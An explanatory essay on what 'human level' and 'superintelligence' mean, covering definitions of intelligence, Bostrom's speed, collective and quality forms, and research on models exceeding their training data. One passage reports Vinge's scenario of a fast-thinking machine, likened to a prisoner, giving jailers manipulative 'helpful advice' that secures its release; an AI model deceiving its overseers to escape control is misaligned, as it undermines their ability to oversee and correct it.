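# Intelligence beyond human level, and what the Turing test can say about it

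## What do "human level" and "superintelligence" mean?

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one yet, although AI systems already outperform people at many tasks, from chess to predicting the shapes of proteins. The Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the "imitation game", is the best-known way of judging a machine's mind by its behaviour. An interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. Because the test takes a human being as its standard, it is not obvious what it could reveal about a machine that is better than people. The answer depends partly on what "intelligence", "human level" and "superintelligence" mean. Researchers use these terms in several senses, and a machine can qualify under one sense but not another.

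### Intelligence as success across many tasks

There is no standard definition of intelligence. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and others in AI. The psychologist Howard Gardner tied intelligence to solving problems that some culture values. Edwin Boring defined it in 1923 as whatever intelligence tests measure, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems. Legg and Hutter read most of the definitions as involving an agent that acts in some environment, does well or badly at some goal there, and can adapt when the goal or the environment changes. From this they drew their own definition of intelligence, which is how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

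The most important word in this definition is "wide". A thermostat achieves its goal in one environment but is useless in any other. The definition doesn't mention learning or understanding because Legg and Hutter regard them as implied, since an agent without them would fail in too many environments.

The definition also doesn't consider how much time or resources a machine uses. Other researchers had built limits on these into their definitions, but Legg and Hutter called this "either superfluous, or wrong" in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). If two machines solved the same problems, one in a minute on a laptop and the other in a month in a data centre, Legg and Hutter would rate them equal unless some of the tasks had deadlines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil would not rate them equal, because he defined intelligence as the best use of limited resources.

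Most AI researchers now use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg (of Legg and Hutter) came up with it independently in 2001.

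### Which humans?

"Human level" covers a wide range, because people differ in ability and groups can do things that individuals cannot. The lowest standard in common use is the performance of the median adult. To measure this, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then calculate the share of people the system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition.

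Even the median depends on who is in the sample. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, count only adults who already have the relevant skill, so a program's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate people. Most adults cannot translate a sentence of Hungarian, so a poor translation program beats the median adult but is much worse than the median translator. Morris and colleagues seem to mix the two samples when they put the image generator DALL-E 2 at the 90th percentile of skilled adults on the ground that its pictures are better than most people could draw.

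A much higher standard is to match the best expert in every field. No single person meets it, since the best chess player is not also the best surgeon and the best novelist. A machine that merely matched these experts would therefore be more capable than any person who has ever lived. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, accept that even a system at ordinary expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though they reserve the word for something stronger.

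The classic definition compares a machine with the most capable individuals. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good, a colleague of Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

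B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. On that view, there is no particular reason for machine intelligence to stop at human level.

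The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name and wording. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) described an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in almost every field, with social skills and wisdom counted alongside scientific creativity. Most people now cite the definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026). The later wording no longer mentions the best brains, so it leaves open which humans the machine has to exceed, and also how. Bostrom's book distinguishes speed superintelligence, which thinks faster; collective superintelligence, which thinks as many coordinated minds; and quality superintelligence, which thinks better.

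A large organisation can outperform the best expert at some tasks but does worse than most people at others, which makes it an uneven standard of comparison. Bostrom noted in 1998 that it took about 400 engineers to produce a new computer chip, and that no individual, however gifted, could have done their work alone. He still refused to call companies or the scientific community superintelligences, arguing that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

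The gap between the expert bar and the organisation bar matters for Good's argument because he compared his machine with any one man, but teams design computers. A machine that surpassed every individual engineer might still improve its own design no faster than the industry already does, unless many copies of it could work at once.

### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues tried to replace the single label "AGI" with a grid. One axis is performance, how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The grid runs from systems with no AI, such as calculator software, to machines that outperform everyone.

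| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
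| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (proteins), Stockfish (chess) | None; this cell is superintelligence |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, so a "Competent" AGI may be superhuman at some things and weak at a few. The tasks have to include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues decline to say how many tasks count as "most". They expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. They do not supply a set of tasks either, so the grid is more useful for describing systems than for measuring them. Its right-hand column is also three years out of date.

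The levels defined by Morris and colleagues are a useful vocabulary because they show how much earlier definitions of AGI differ. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's language models were already AGI because of their breadth; Morris and colleagues place that definition at level 1. Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits level 2. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is closest to level 4. Two people can therefore agree on what the machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

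The generality axis is cruder than the performance axis because it has only two positions, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure AI agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism in 2025 and proposed five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. The performance axis is limited too, because its highest level, Level 5, includes any system that beats every individual human. A machine slightly better than the best people is therefore at the same level as one better than all of them working together.

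### A bar above organisations

Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, place their threshold in that upper region. They define superintelligence as a system that beats large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. As an example of such a group, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. That is roughly an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence would reliably do better than such a group on nearly any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 20,000 members, the machine would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

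The comparison uses a fixed date because people can do more as their tools improve. A research team in 2026 can do things that the same team could not have done in 2010. If machines were always compared with people using the latest tools, a machine's rating would drop whenever the tools improved, even though the machine itself had not changed. Genewein and colleagues give the extreme case, in which people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and handing it the task. Fixing the date rules this out, because ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build a superintelligence.

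Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system is a superintelligence once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected this "human obsolescence" test partly because it may set the bar much higher still, as people working with AI could keep contributing even when it is far into the superhuman range. They also thought the name misleading, because even if people had no thinking left to contribute, they would still be needed to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

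The comparison with the 2010 experts is a thought experiment that fixes the order of magnitude. No one can run it, though historians of science could make a reasonable guess for single problems. The harder objection is to ranking minds against humans at all. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human-level" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. Mastery of chess counted as a pinnacle of intellect until machines achieved it. Any overall score depends on how much weight each ability gets, and equally plausible weightings give different scores. If apes have general intelligence, as they presumably do, it is not clear why humans should be the standard rather than apes.

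Genewein and colleagues answer the charge of vagueness by treating intelligence as a continuum, modeled on the Legg–Hutter score (an agent's expected reward across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more). They argue that exact thresholds matter little if AGI and superintelligence lie far apart on this continuum. This seems right, but it does not settle the dispute about how to weight tasks, because favoring simpler tasks is itself a choice of weights.

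### Narrow and general

A system can be far above human level at one task without being a superintelligence. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, and Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at that task. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude both AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo from superintelligence. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish could keep improving at chess indefinitely without getting closer to superintelligence. The cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel put it, and a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move even with a chessboard in full view of its camera.

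Narrow ability can still matter a great deal. Strictly speaking, Good's intelligence explosion, for instance, requires superhuman skill only at designing machines.

The line was easy to draw when each superhuman system did only one thing, but it is harder now. Genewein and colleagues list feats from 2026 that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Language models did this work, and they can also draft a letter or explain a tax form. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI. They conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start, in which case there may never be a machine that is just at human level.

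### Tests of ability and tests of likeness

So far "human level" has meant doing as well as a human, but it can also mean behaving like one. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, describes a standard view on which an AGI must be indistinguishable from a normal person in how it behaves on ordinary cognitive tasks. A machine that did everything better than people, but in a recognisably different way, would not count as AGI on this view.

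Behavioural tests, which judge a system only by what it does, also differ in whether they measure ability or likeness to a person. An examination or a chess match measures ability. So does the procedure in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), in which an agent works through a large sample of simulated environments and the tester combines its results into one value. The procedure doesn't restrict how the agent works internally. The Turing test measures likeness, because the machine succeeds when the interrogator mistakes it for a person.

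Morris and colleagues want to define AGI by ability alone. They argue that in practice the Turing test often shows how easy it is to fool people, and that the language models of 2023 passed some versions of it while performing at the "Emerging" level on most tasks. Burnell and colleagues and Genewein and colleagues also judge systems by what they can accomplish. Shane Legg co-wrote all three papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it seems.

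For a weak machine, it makes little difference whether a test measures ability or resemblance to a person, because a program that gets better at conversation or arithmetic usually also becomes harder to tell from a person. Beyond human level, greater ability can make a machine easier to identify. If an interrogator asks for the product of two twelve-digit numbers, an instant correct answer earns full marks for ability but reveals that a machine produced it.

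However, tests of ability can also have a human limit. A percentile shows what share of people a system beats, but not by how much, so a system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample gets the same score as one that is a thousand times better. Even the top of the human range is hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's maximum as a practical standard because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

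## In what ways could an intelligence exceed ours?

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality. They suit different tasks, and the case for quality is much harder to state precisely than the case for speed.

### Thinking faster

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do all that a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as the original brain does. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, a year of thought would take about 32 seconds, and a thousand years would take just under nine hours.

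To such a mind, the physical world would seem almost frozen. A teacup that falls one metre hits the floor in a little under half a second, which would feel like about 75 minutes at 10,000 times human speed. Long-distance communication would also seem slow. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to reach the opposite side of the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours at a million times human speed. Bostrom therefore expects very fast minds to prefer digital work, and to run on computers in the same building if they need to talk to each other.

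Electronic parts make such speeds conceivable. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and optical links carry them about two million times faster. Faster signals also allow a bigger machine. Bostrom calculates that a brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres for any two parts of it to exchange a signal and a reply within a hundredth of a second. An electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet and still meet that time limit.

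These figures compare components, and a mind is slower than its fastest component. The brain makes up for slow neurons by using almost 100 billion of them at once, and nobody knows how many processor cycles it takes to do the work of one neuron. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) described a 1992 workshop where most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute much more than generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 would have been up to ten billion times less powerful than the brain. A whole mind could therefore speed up by far less than a factor of ten million, even on good hardware.

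In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) doubted that raw speed has much to do with intelligence. He argued that recognising patterns depends on a large memory that can be searched reliably, and that anyone who wants more speed can add processors in parallel. Legg and Hutter would partly agree, since their definition of intelligence ignores how long a machine takes unless the task has a deadline. But many human problems have a deadline, if only because human lifespans are limited. No single mathematician could finish a proof that takes 500 years of thought, but a mind 10,000 times faster would finish it in under three weeks. Adding processors, as Wilks suggests, also works only if the problem can be split into parts.

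### Thinking as many minds

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system, including any company, university or government, across many very general domains. In 1998 Bostrom refused to call the scientific community a superintelligence, and his 2014 definition still excludes it. He says that today's collectives would have to improve very greatly to qualify, far more than they would if the world's population grew by 50 percent.

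His example is an imaginary planet, MegaEarth, with our communications technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

A group of 700,000 Einsteins probably wouldn't discover 700,000 times as much as one. Readers of Bostrom's book argued about this in 2014 in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on one of its chapters. One reader, PhilGoetz, used four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, in which case the extra scientists added nothing. He blamed the way science is organised, because researchers can read only so many papers and most new work goes unnoticed. Others replied that earlier scientists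 had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each new experiment had to be far more complicated than the last.

PhilGoetz's estimate is informal, and another participant conceded that nobody had evidence to separate the explanations. Which explanation is right matters for comparing the forms, though, because a shortage of easy discoveries would slow down a fast mind or a better mind as much as a crowd, while a shortage of attention is mainly a problem for crowds. Copies of one program might suffer less from a shortage of attention than people do. Bostrom describes a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal and therefore no rivalries. Its members could synchronise their memories every hour, so that each would know what the others had just learned.

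### Speed against numbers

One mind that runs 10,000 times faster and a team of 10,000 copies have the same total capacity, but they do not finish the same work at the same time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from numbers. If a fraction *s* of a task has to happen in sequence, and *N* workers share the rest equally, then:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

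Suppose 5 percent of a task has to happen in sequence. With 10,000 copies of a mind, the speed-up is 1 / (0.05 + 0.95 / 10,000), or about 20. More copies would hardly help, because the sequential part alone takes a twentieth of the original time. A single mind that is 10,000 times faster also speeds up the sequential part, so it finishes the whole task 10,000 times faster. If a project would take one person 20 years, the copies would need about a year and the faster mind about 18 hours.

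The formula overstates what the copies would achieve, since it leaves out the time they spend communicating. The comparison also overstates what the fast mind would achieve, because it leaves out the parts of the project that aren't thinking. If 5 percent of the project is waiting for cells to grow or for a telescope to collect light, the fast mind cannot shorten that part, and its speed-up is also about 20. Speed has the clearest advantage in mathematics, programming and other work that can be done entirely inside a computer.

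*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. The notes conclude that a speed intelligence can do almost anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. A possible exception is work that benefits from varied knowledge and approaches, although a fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

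It is still easier to run more copies of an AI than to make each copy faster. A developer with twice as many computers can run twice as many copies of a program but cannot necessarily make one copy think twice as fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, developers could run 10 billion AI instances for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothetical, partly because investment may not keep growing at its current rate and partly because larger models could use up much of the extra computing power.

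### Thinking better

Bostrom's quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that this is murky, because nobody has experienced minds above the human range. He says such a mind would surpass human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence surpasses that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Bostrom attributes much of the difference between humans and other animals to specific features of the human brain, which support complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning. The difference does not come from speed or numbers, since elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, and ants live in large, well-organised societies.

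Bostrom's second example is people who lack one particular ability. Someone with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but is otherwise normal. Musical ability evidently needs specialised circuitry as well as general brainpower. Bostrom suggests that there may be other useful abilities for which no human has the circuitry, and that a mind with such an ability would be superintelligent if the ability were as important as language.

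Vinge had drawn a similar distinction in 1993. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more, which he found hard to describe. To explain the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. He thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog first. He thought weak superhumanity could still be dangerous, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would have years to devise "helpful advice" that would also lead to the prisoner's release.

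Vinge's weak superhumanity is the same as Bostrom's speed superintelligence. Strong superhumanity is broader than quality superintelligence, because Vinge expected such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. Bostrom would count that partly as collective superintelligence. He accepts that the boundary between collective and quality superintelligence is blurred, since a collective whose members became integrated enough would become a single mind and might then be a quality superintelligence.

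Quality should matter most for problems whose parts all depend on one another, so that nobody can solve or check them piece by piece. Bostrom's example is *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone. An office building full of hack writers probably could not have produced a novel as good. Some strategy and some scientific breakthroughs may also depend on quality in this way. The animal comparison is good evidence that minds can differ in quality, but weaker evidence that there is another large step above the human level. Whether that step would lead to a different kind of mind is a separate dispute.

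### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom defines a system's direct reach as the tasks it can already do. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do after building something better. He doubts that the three forms can be ranked by direct reach, because so much depends on how fast, how numerous or how good the minds are. He argues that their indirect reaches are equal, since any one form could in time develop the technology to create the others. Human intelligence has the same indirect reach if people can eventually build a superintelligence of any form, but an existing superintelligence would probably build the other forms much sooner than people would.

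The argument is easiest to accept for the step from quality to speed or numbers, which mostly requires better engineering. The step from speed to quality is harder to accept. If a thousand years of fast dog thought would never produce a human insight, as Vinge suggests, then the same amount of fast human thought might never produce the insights of a mind above ours.

A good reply is that nobody has to understand an ability to create it. Evolution produced human brains without understanding anything. Engineers train programs that play Go or predict protein structures far better than the engineers can, and they can explain only part of how those programs work. A dog cannot set up this kind of search for better programs, but people can, and a fast mind could run many more such searches. It could therefore plausibly reach a higher quality of intelligence wherever it can recognise an improvement.

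According to Genewein and colleagues, the pace of AI progress depends on how fast inputs grow and how quickly their returns diminish. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, even exponential growth in computing power produces only steady progress. AI systems that improve AI research could make growth faster than exponential, but growth in finite systems usually flattens out long before it runs away. Nobody knows at what level that would happen in AI.

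A fast mind would also have to wait for its experiments. Training a new system takes chips, electricity and time, and a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience a three-month training run as 2,500 years. Even if Bostrom is right that the forms have equal indirect reach, they might not arrive close together.

### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow as computers become more powerful. They do not sort these advantages by Bostrom's forms, but most fit one form better than the others.

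| Advantage | What it consists of | Form it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Language models already take in several books in seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | More computing power can run each step sooner, or run more steps side by side | Speed, or collective if the steps run side by side |
| Working memory and memorisation | A machine can hold far more in mind than the four or five items a person can | Quality |
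| Substrate independence | A program can move to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while it is running | Speed |
| Lossless replication | A developer can copy, pause and restore a program together with everything it remembers | Collective |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Copies can exchange recordings of what they did, or the changes that learning made to them | Collective |

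The case for speed and collective superintelligence is therefore fairly concrete, while the case for quality superintelligence rests on memory. Bostrom thinks a larger working memory might let a mind grasp at a glance complicated relationships that people have to work through slowly. But a larger memory could also have the opposite effect. Genewein and colleagues discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit may never need such models. Training on human text seems to give machines some of our abstractions anyway, though Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it gives them enough.

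Sharing experience also has a limit. A copy that studies a recording of another copy's decisions may not be able to tell which action caused which result, so it can learn less from the recording than from acting for itself.

Two advantages on Bostrom's longer list have more to do with quality. Programmers can edit software, for instance by adding simulated neurons to one region of an emulated brain to see what happens. They could also build in new specialised abilities. Although seeing takes an enormous amount of computation, it feels effortless to people because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. A mind with dedicated machinery for engineering or programming might find those just as easy. More computing power makes such changes easier to try, but it does not guarantee that any of them will work.

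### Learning from people and exceeding them

Language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, so it seems natural to suppose that they could at best equal the people they learned from.

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a reader predicting the primes from the product has to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists report in a paper what their experiment showed, but a reader predicting the results section would have to know how the experiment was going to turn out. Training a system to predict text therefore continues to reward improvement after the system reaches human level.

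Most critics who replied to the essay accepted that conclusion but objected to Yudkowsky's further claim that the task is harder than being a human, since being a human is not a task with a maximum score either. They also pointed out that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to what a particular system will achieve. One reviewer added that the question had become academic by 2024, because developers no longer relied on predicting human text alone. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that "predictor" describes how a model learns and does not settle what the model is. At a comparable level of description, people are predictors too, because they predict their next sensory inputs.

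Even a superhuman predictor might not produce superhuman text. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a careless character and makes the character's mistakes on purpose. A system that predicts human writing perfectly and writes from those predictions will make human mistakes at the human rate, so something else has to bring out its extra ability.

#### Averaging out errors

One way an intelligence could exceed ours is by cancelling the mistakes of many people against each other. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this is possible. They say a model "transcends" its sources if its expected score is higher than that of the best expert who supplied its training data. In their basic setting, all the experts answer the same kinds of question equally often, so a perfect imitator learns the average of their behaviour. Its expected score is then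 the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's.

A model that imitates chess players can play better than they do if its "temperature" is lowered. This setting controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answer. Suppose that in a chess position the players choose the best move 40 percent of the time and each of six bad moves 10 percent of the time. At normal temperature the model also finds the best move 40 percent of the time. At a temperature near zero it plays the most probable move, which here is the best one, almost every time. This amounts to taking a majority vote among the players, and it works only if they make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, the model will make it almost every time.

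Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with small language models that learned chess from written records of games on the website Lichess. They did not give the models a board or a list of the rules. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500 against the chess program Stockfish. The 1500 model did not play better than the players it learned from. Those players varied less in their choice of moves, so there was probably less error to average out.

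The gain came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, which suggests that the model was avoiding occasional blunders. A rating of 1500 is still far below a chess master's. Zhang and colleagues say that they removed errors and have no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise.

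In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an artificial world of fictional facts so that they could control what each simulated expert knew. When each expert knew 20 percent of the facts and made random errors about the rest, a model that learned from 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly.

Real people often share the same misconceptions, in which case a vote fails. A model can still do better than any single source if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert correct knowledge of just 1 or 10 percent of the facts, and made the experts more likely to write about subjects on which they were accurate. With enough experts, the model became nearly perfect. For two experts, *a* and *b*, they proved that beating both requires:

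E[(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b)] > 0

Here *r* is how well an expert does on a question, *g* is the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert, and E is the average over all the questions in the test. The condition is that the better-informed expert on a subject must also write more about it. *REALM* (2026) describes a training method that can help when the data don't meet this condition. Treating all annotators as equally expert makes a model worse, but the method can estimate each annotator's reliability using only the record of who supplied which label.

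The most interesting case is a model answering a question that no expert could. For example, one expert might know where a person was born, and another might know who governs that place. When Abreu and colleagues asked a model to combine such pairs of facts, it got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing strategy, and more than 60 percent when it could write out the intermediate step first. So a model trained on human writing can answer questions that none of the writers could. However, these are modest combinations of existing knowledge, and Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

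#### Learning from results

A model can also learn from results instead of from examples. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct, code passes its tests or a proof is valid, and training can reward the model accordingly. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is one reason reinforcement learning, or training by reward, became central to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 from 2024 onwards. The method does not require a human to have found the solution first.

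Chess shows how much the training method can matter. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate human players levelled off at a rating of around 1500. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and being rewarded for winning, went far beyond the best human players. Zhang and colleagues note that it also beat the version of Stockfish that was then the leading chess program.

With language models the evidence is more mixed. In a common training method, the model makes several attempts at a problem and gets a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one. The method then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training makes attempts that score above zero more likely and those below zero less likely. If every attempt fails, however, all the rewards equal the average, so the model learns nothing from problems that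 are beyond its ability.

Researchers look for this effect by comparing how often a model succeeds on its first try with how often it succeeds at least once in many tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that training on checkable answers often improved first-try success without improving success over many tries, and sometimes made the latter worse. The model had become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, but it hadn't learned to solve new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the original model solved only occasionally. Training commits the model to one approach, so it loses rarer approaches that sometimes worked.

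Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five small models on competition mathematics. Standard training lowered the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 256 tries by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then gave the models a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at the edge of each model's ability, followed by ordinary reward training. After three rounds, the share was 9.8 points higher than in the original models. So the limit can move, but in this experiment it moved with a teacher's help, which would not be available to a system already better than every teacher.

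These small models are a poor guide to the limits of the method. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve, and studies that reached more favourable conclusions by judging the reasoning as well as the final answer. Much larger systems have since produced results that no person had found. Among the 2026 feats, Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems, and a proposed computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. AI also found, checked and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating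 system.

Systems that started from human text have therefore gone beyond their sources in at least some fields. The list doesn't separate the causes of these results, so it is unclear how much comes from better thinking and how much from speed or a very large number of attempts. Nearly all of these feats are in fields where a computer can check the answer. That isn't possible in teaching, politics or literature, which is one reason to expect a machine's abilities to be uneven.

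## What mixtures of strengths and weaknesses can a mind have?

If a machine is far better than people at mathematics and worse than them at teaching, a single number for its intelligence leaves out most of what matters about it. The philosopher Aaron Sloman argued in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984) that there is neither a single boundary between things with minds and things without, nor a smooth scale from one to the other. A mind is a collection of capacities, and an animal or a machine can have some of them without the rest. Sloman wanted researchers to work out which capacities can go together and what each combination makes possible.

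Murray Shanahan, who works on AI and the philosophy of mind, mapped possible minds in his 2016 essay *Conscious Exotica* by how human-like they are and by their capacity for consciousness. A brick is at zero on both axes, and people are high on both. Shanahan was especially interested in the parts of the map that no known creature occupies. A machine might behave very much like a person but have little capacity for consciousness, or it might be conscious but quite unlike us.

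Neither of Shanahan's axes measures ability, so a superb chess program and a poor one would be at almost the same place on his map. To describe what a mind can do, researchers usually borrow other axes from psychology and score each mental ability separately.

### Why one number works for people

Psychologists sum up a person's intelligence in one number, the IQ score, but an IQ is closer to a ranking than to an amount. It shows how far a person is from the average of a reference group, which is set at 100, and the scale has no zero point. Someone with an IQ of 140 is therefore not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. The steps on that scale are uneven, since corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one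 step above corundum and about four times as hard.

Brock relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that a real quantity, such as length, consists of smaller amounts that add up. Researchers have to show that an attribute has this structure before they can treat it as a quantity, and Michell thought psychologists had skipped that step.

Percentiles, like the Mohs scale, have steps of unequal size. If scores follow a normal curve, the step from the 98th to the 99th percentile is about eleven times as large, in standard deviations, as the step from the 50th to the 51st.

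A single score is still useful for people because their abilities tend to be correlated. As Brock acknowledges, Charles Spearman found in 1904 that children who scored highly on one type of mental test usually scored highly on others. A person's results on a few tests are therefore a fair guide to the rest. This doesn't have to hold for machines. A chess program's rating, for example, doesn't predict how well it can do arithmetic or spell.

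### Ten faculties and a human baseline

A cognitive profile scores each mental faculty separately. The framework by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others. For each of the ten, the profile shows the share of people the system outperforms.

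Burnell and colleagues want the test questions to be private, so that a system cannot have seen the answers in training, and they want an independent party to check the tests and the results. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, because a system's score on one task can depend more on the format than on the faculty. People and machines should also have the same tools. If the machine can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory.

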